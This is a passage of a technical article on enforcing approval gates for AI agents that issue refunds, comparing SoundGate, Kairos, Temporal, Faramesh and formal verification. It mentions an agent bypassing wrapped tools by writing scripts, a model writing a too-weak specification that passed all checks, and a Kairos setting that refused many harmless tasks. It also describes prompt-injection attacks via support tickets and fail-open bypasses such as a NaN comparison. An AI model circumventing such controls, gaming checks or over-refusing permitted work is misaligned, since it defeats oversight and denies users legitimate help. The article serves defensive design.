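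4. **Cancellation.** If staff cancel the run, SoundGate drops its held refunds and refuses anything that a leftover thread submits later.

Only the submitted side effect waits, so other branches can keep reading order records. A refusal comes back as an ordinary tool result, so it doesn't trigger the framework's exception handlers.

SoundGate doesn't examine the refund itself. If it relies on `check_refund` for the decision and `check_refund` crashes before sending one, the refund stays held, so the check fails closed. But if the surrounding code turns the crash into "approved", SoundGate releases the refund.

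The key must stay the same when a node restarts, like the idempotency keys described earlier. A new random key on each attempt would still let the $6 delivery refund, which needs no approval, go out twice, so Khan is too generous in saying that mistakes with keys fail safely.

The rules also guarantee at most one payment, but they don't guarantee that the payment happens. SoundGate records the release before the payment, so if the program crashes in between, SoundGate returns "duplicate" on a retry and the customer never receives the money. The shop therefore needs to compare SoundGate's releases with the provider's records.

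### Covering every route

SoundGate's guarantee depends on complete mediation, so every route to a side effect has to pass through the gate. Khan leaves this to whoever deploys SoundGate, and describes several ways to achieve it:

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper on each tool | Tools that developers remember to wrap | Forgotten tools |
| A scan of the source code | Direct calls to known payment functions | Calls inside other packages, or to functions chosen at run time |
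| A Linux network that contains only the gate | All network traffic from the tool's process | Files, shared memory and messages to other local programs |
| A Linux kernel filter on outgoing traffic | Connections and messages to any address except the gate | The same local channels |
| Linux kernel limits on files and system calls | The local channels that someone has restricted | Any channel left unrestricted |

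If the shop relies only on wrappers, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap makes payments without approval. On a restricted network, that tool can't connect, so the developer sees an error the first time it runs.

Khan ran all five Python frameworks on such a network, and SoundGate still blocked every violation it was meant to block. But those tests used scripted agents that needed no outside connection, and a real refund has to reach the payment provider. The shop would need a small payment service outside the restricted network to hold the provider's credentials and pay only the refunds SoundGate had released.

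Wrappers work poorly for a coding agent, because it can write a script that does the same thing as a wrapped tool. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file and network operations that leave it. A tool call and a script look the same at that boundary. Kairos can hold a doubtful file change or request until there is more evidence to decide on it, while the agent keeps working, sometimes with a stand-in reply.

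On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent still completed about as many harmless tasks as it did undefended. Kairos normally sends any action its written policy can't clear to a language model, which can be wrong. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse those actions instead, the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The virtual machine guarantees that the agent's actions reach the monitor, but not that the monitor judges them correctly.

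### Results and cost

Khan tested SoundGate on all six frameworks from the earlier measurements, and it blocked every violation found in them. For CrewAI, this covered only cancellation and timeouts, because CrewAI has no approval pause to repair. In the live LangGraph test, where 215 of 1,200 runs had leaked, none leaked with SoundGate. With SoundGate, the instruction planted in a support ticket did not get a refund through in any of 400 runs.

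A gate that refused everything would score just as well on those tests, so Khan also ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench with and without SoundGate. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. Releasing a change took a median of 1.1 ms, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Eight tasks had different outcomes with and without the gate, but in three of those the agent succeeded only with it, so Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success. Approval was immediate in this test, so the 1.1 ms excludes the time a person would take to decide.

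By default, SoundGate keeps its records in memory and loses them if it restarts. A shop that handles refunds would need to log them to disk, which is somewhat slower. With the disk log, a typical request took 7 to 11 ms on Khan's workstation, which is still short compared with a payment call or a model's reply. SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 clients in that mode.

The wrapper is 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and none of the frameworks needed changes to its source code. Most of the integration work is finding every tool that can cause a side effect.

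### Proofs, tests and exclusions

Khan used two proof tools, Verus and TLAPS, to show that in a simplified model of its rules, SoundGate never releases a rejected side effect, releases any side effect twice, or grants a release to a cancelled run. A model checker then tried every possible order of requests in small systems, covering about 75 million distinct states in the largest, and found no violation.

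The proofs apply to the model, and only testing supports the claim that the Rust program behaves the same way. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and their results never differed. Another tool explored how two threads could interleave in the real code and found no failures. None of the 180,000 malformed messages sent to the server caused a release.

This work found two bugs. An early version released a held refund if a second request for it was marked as not needing approval, and a later approval could then release it again. The check for a pending refund in the outline above prevents this. The other bug let SoundGate record a refund as both released and rejected. Such errors in a program this small are a good reason to test any home-made gate heavily.

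The gate in *Agenra* (2026) runs the same functions whose properties its developers proved in Lean, a proof assistant, which narrows the gap between the proof and the running program. The gate also uses up an approval before the tool runs, so a second call can't reuse it. The design still depends on Python code to pass calls to the gate and on reviewers to judge them correctly.

Khan lists several things that SoundGate doesn't do:

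- It doesn't detect planted instructions or tell whether a reviewer made a good decision.
- It can't recall a payment after releasing it.
- It doesn't coordinate payments that happen in stages. If staff approve a card authorization and later reject the charge, the authorization stays in place.
- It doesn't set a deadline for decisions. A refund can wait forever unless a separate timer rejects it.

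SoundGate can require a cryptographic signature on each decision, which stops a program without the secret key from forging an approval. Anyone who steals the key can still approve refunds.

### What Temporal fixes

Some developers would instead move the agent to a durable-execution engine, which records a process's progress so that it can continue after a crash. Besides the earlier approval test, Khan tested how one such engine, Temporal, handles resuming, cancelling and timing out. Side effects should go in steps called activities, whose results Temporal saves. After a restart, Temporal reruns the surrounding code but uses the saved results instead of repeating the activities.

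| Test | Result in Temporal |
|---|---|
| Resuming after an approval | The earlier side effect happened once |
| Action in parallel with the approval wait | It happened before the decision |
| Cancelling a blocking activity | The side effect still happened, unless the activity regularly reported its progress |
| Timing out | The side effect happened after the timeout |

For the first test, Khan shut down the program while it was waiting for approval and had a new program rebuild the run from its history. The delivery refund that LangGraph pays twice would go out only once under these conditions.

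Khan limited each activity to one attempt, so the first result doesn't cover retries. If an activity pays a refund and crashes before Temporal saves the result, a retry could pay it again, so the payment still needs an idempotency key.

Khan recommends a durable-execution engine for new systems, but considers it a rewrite to move an existing agent to one. A developer who adopts Temporal for its approvals still has to put the refund after the decision or add a gate. The SoundGate wrapper worked unchanged inside Temporal activities.

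### Proving a framework's own code

*Containment Verification* puts the guarantee in the framework itself by proving that PocketFlow's main loop obeys a written policy. The policy limits file reads to one folder, tool calls to an approved list, and the run to a maximum number of steps.

This is a stronger guarantee than a test can give, but it covers less than the shop needs. If `issue_refund` is on the approved list, the policy permits every refund, because it has no rule about approvals or earlier payments. The formal model also leaves out concurrency, so it can't show whether a refund runs at the same time as an approval question.

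Like SoundGate, the proof assumes that every outside action passes through the verified loop, a condition *Containment Verification* calls "effect exclusivity". A direct Python call bypasses the loop, and a general shell tool would make the guarantee nearly useless, because allowing the tool allows any command it can run.

A proof can also succeed because its rule is too weak. Language models wrote the specifications for this project, and automatic checks rejected those that were too weak. In one experiment, a model left empty a field that a safety rule depended on. Every run then satisfied the rule, and the specification passed all the checks.

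### Can a framework refuse an action?

SoundGate waits for a decision made elsewhere, but other external gates make the decision by applying written rules. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same refund are treated the same. The gate then permits, defers or denies the action and signs the result. The program that carries out the action should run it only with a valid signed permit. The median decision took 2.2 ms, and the gate denied or deferred all 200 actions in tests with timeouts and an emergency shutdown.

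Fatmi calls the gate non-bypassable but assumes that whatever carries out the action follows the gate's decisions. A payment provider that accepts the shop's ordinary API key won't check for a signed permit, so the shop again has to keep that key away from the agent. By Fatmi's definition, about seven in 10,000 attempted actions also ran without a valid permit in normal operation. Fatmi attributes these to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but a gate should stop those.

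LangGraph can refuse an action, although the case for Faramesh rests partly on the incorrect claim that this is "structurally impossible" in LangGraph and other orchestration frameworks. In Khan's random graphs, LangGraph held back all 363 actions downstream of an approval gate, and a conditional edge can keep a rejected refund from running. The OpenAI Agents SDK can also reject a tool call before it starts.

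*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. None of them checks by default whether the values in a tool call are authorized. In a test with a fixed malicious call, LangChain changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The frameworks can block such a call if developers add an approval step.

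Rules enforced outside the framework can still be inaccurate. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared gate for several kinds of agent. In the paper's 300-case test, the gate stopped about 95% of the actions it should have blocked, but also about 8% of legitimate ones.

### When the gate fails open

An external gate can have the same weakness as the checks it replaces. Mellafe Zuvic found one in an early version of ScopeGate, a gate that limits the size of payments. The fault was in a comparison like this:

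```python
if amount > 200:
    return "deny"
return "allow"
```

Python's JSON parser accepts `NaN`, a value meaning "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with `NaN` is false, so the gate's test for values over the limit didn't block it. The corrected gate accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit, and denies the call if the check raises an exception.

A wrapper can also fail open. If it catches a connection error and pays anyway, every refund goes through unchecked while the gate is down. SoundGate's wrapper refuses the refund instead, which Khan confirmed by killing the server mid-session. Refusing makes the gate a single point of failure, since one outage stops refunds from every agent that uses it. Khan also built a version that runs on three servers. In a single demonstration, when the leading server was killed, another took over within two seconds and still refused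 to repeat a refund that had already been released.

Faramesh has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them. It's useful for trying out new rules, but if a shop forgot to turn it off, refunds logged as denied would still be paid.

### When native fixes are enough

Many shops won't need a separate gate. The frameworks' own features can fix most of these failures when a developer knows about them:

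| Failure | Native fix | When a gate is still useful |
|---|---|---|
| The refund runs beside its check | An edge from the check to the refund, or a guardrail in blocking mode | Several agents or frameworks can issue refunds |
| The refund runs beside the approval question | An edge from the approval to the refund, or an approval setting on the tool | Developers often add new routes to the refund |
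| A broken check lets the refund through | A fail-closed setting, such as `onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code | The framework can't detect the fault |
| Resuming repeats the payment | A stable idempotency key | The provider doesn't support keys |
| A cancelled tool still pays | An asynchronous tool, or a check for cancellation just before paying | The tool's code can't be changed, but its outgoing request can pass through a gate |

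For one agent with one refund tool and no shell access, the native fixes are probably the better choice. They don't add a server that can go down, and they can be checked with the audit's fault tests. A gate becomes more worthwhile as tools and frameworks are added, because each new route is another place where a developer can forget a setting.

A shop that runs its own payment service can more simply have that service require a recorded approval for each refund and refuse to use the same approval twice. If only that service holds the provider's credentials, the check applies to every agent, whatever its framework, and to any old script that still tries to issue refunds.
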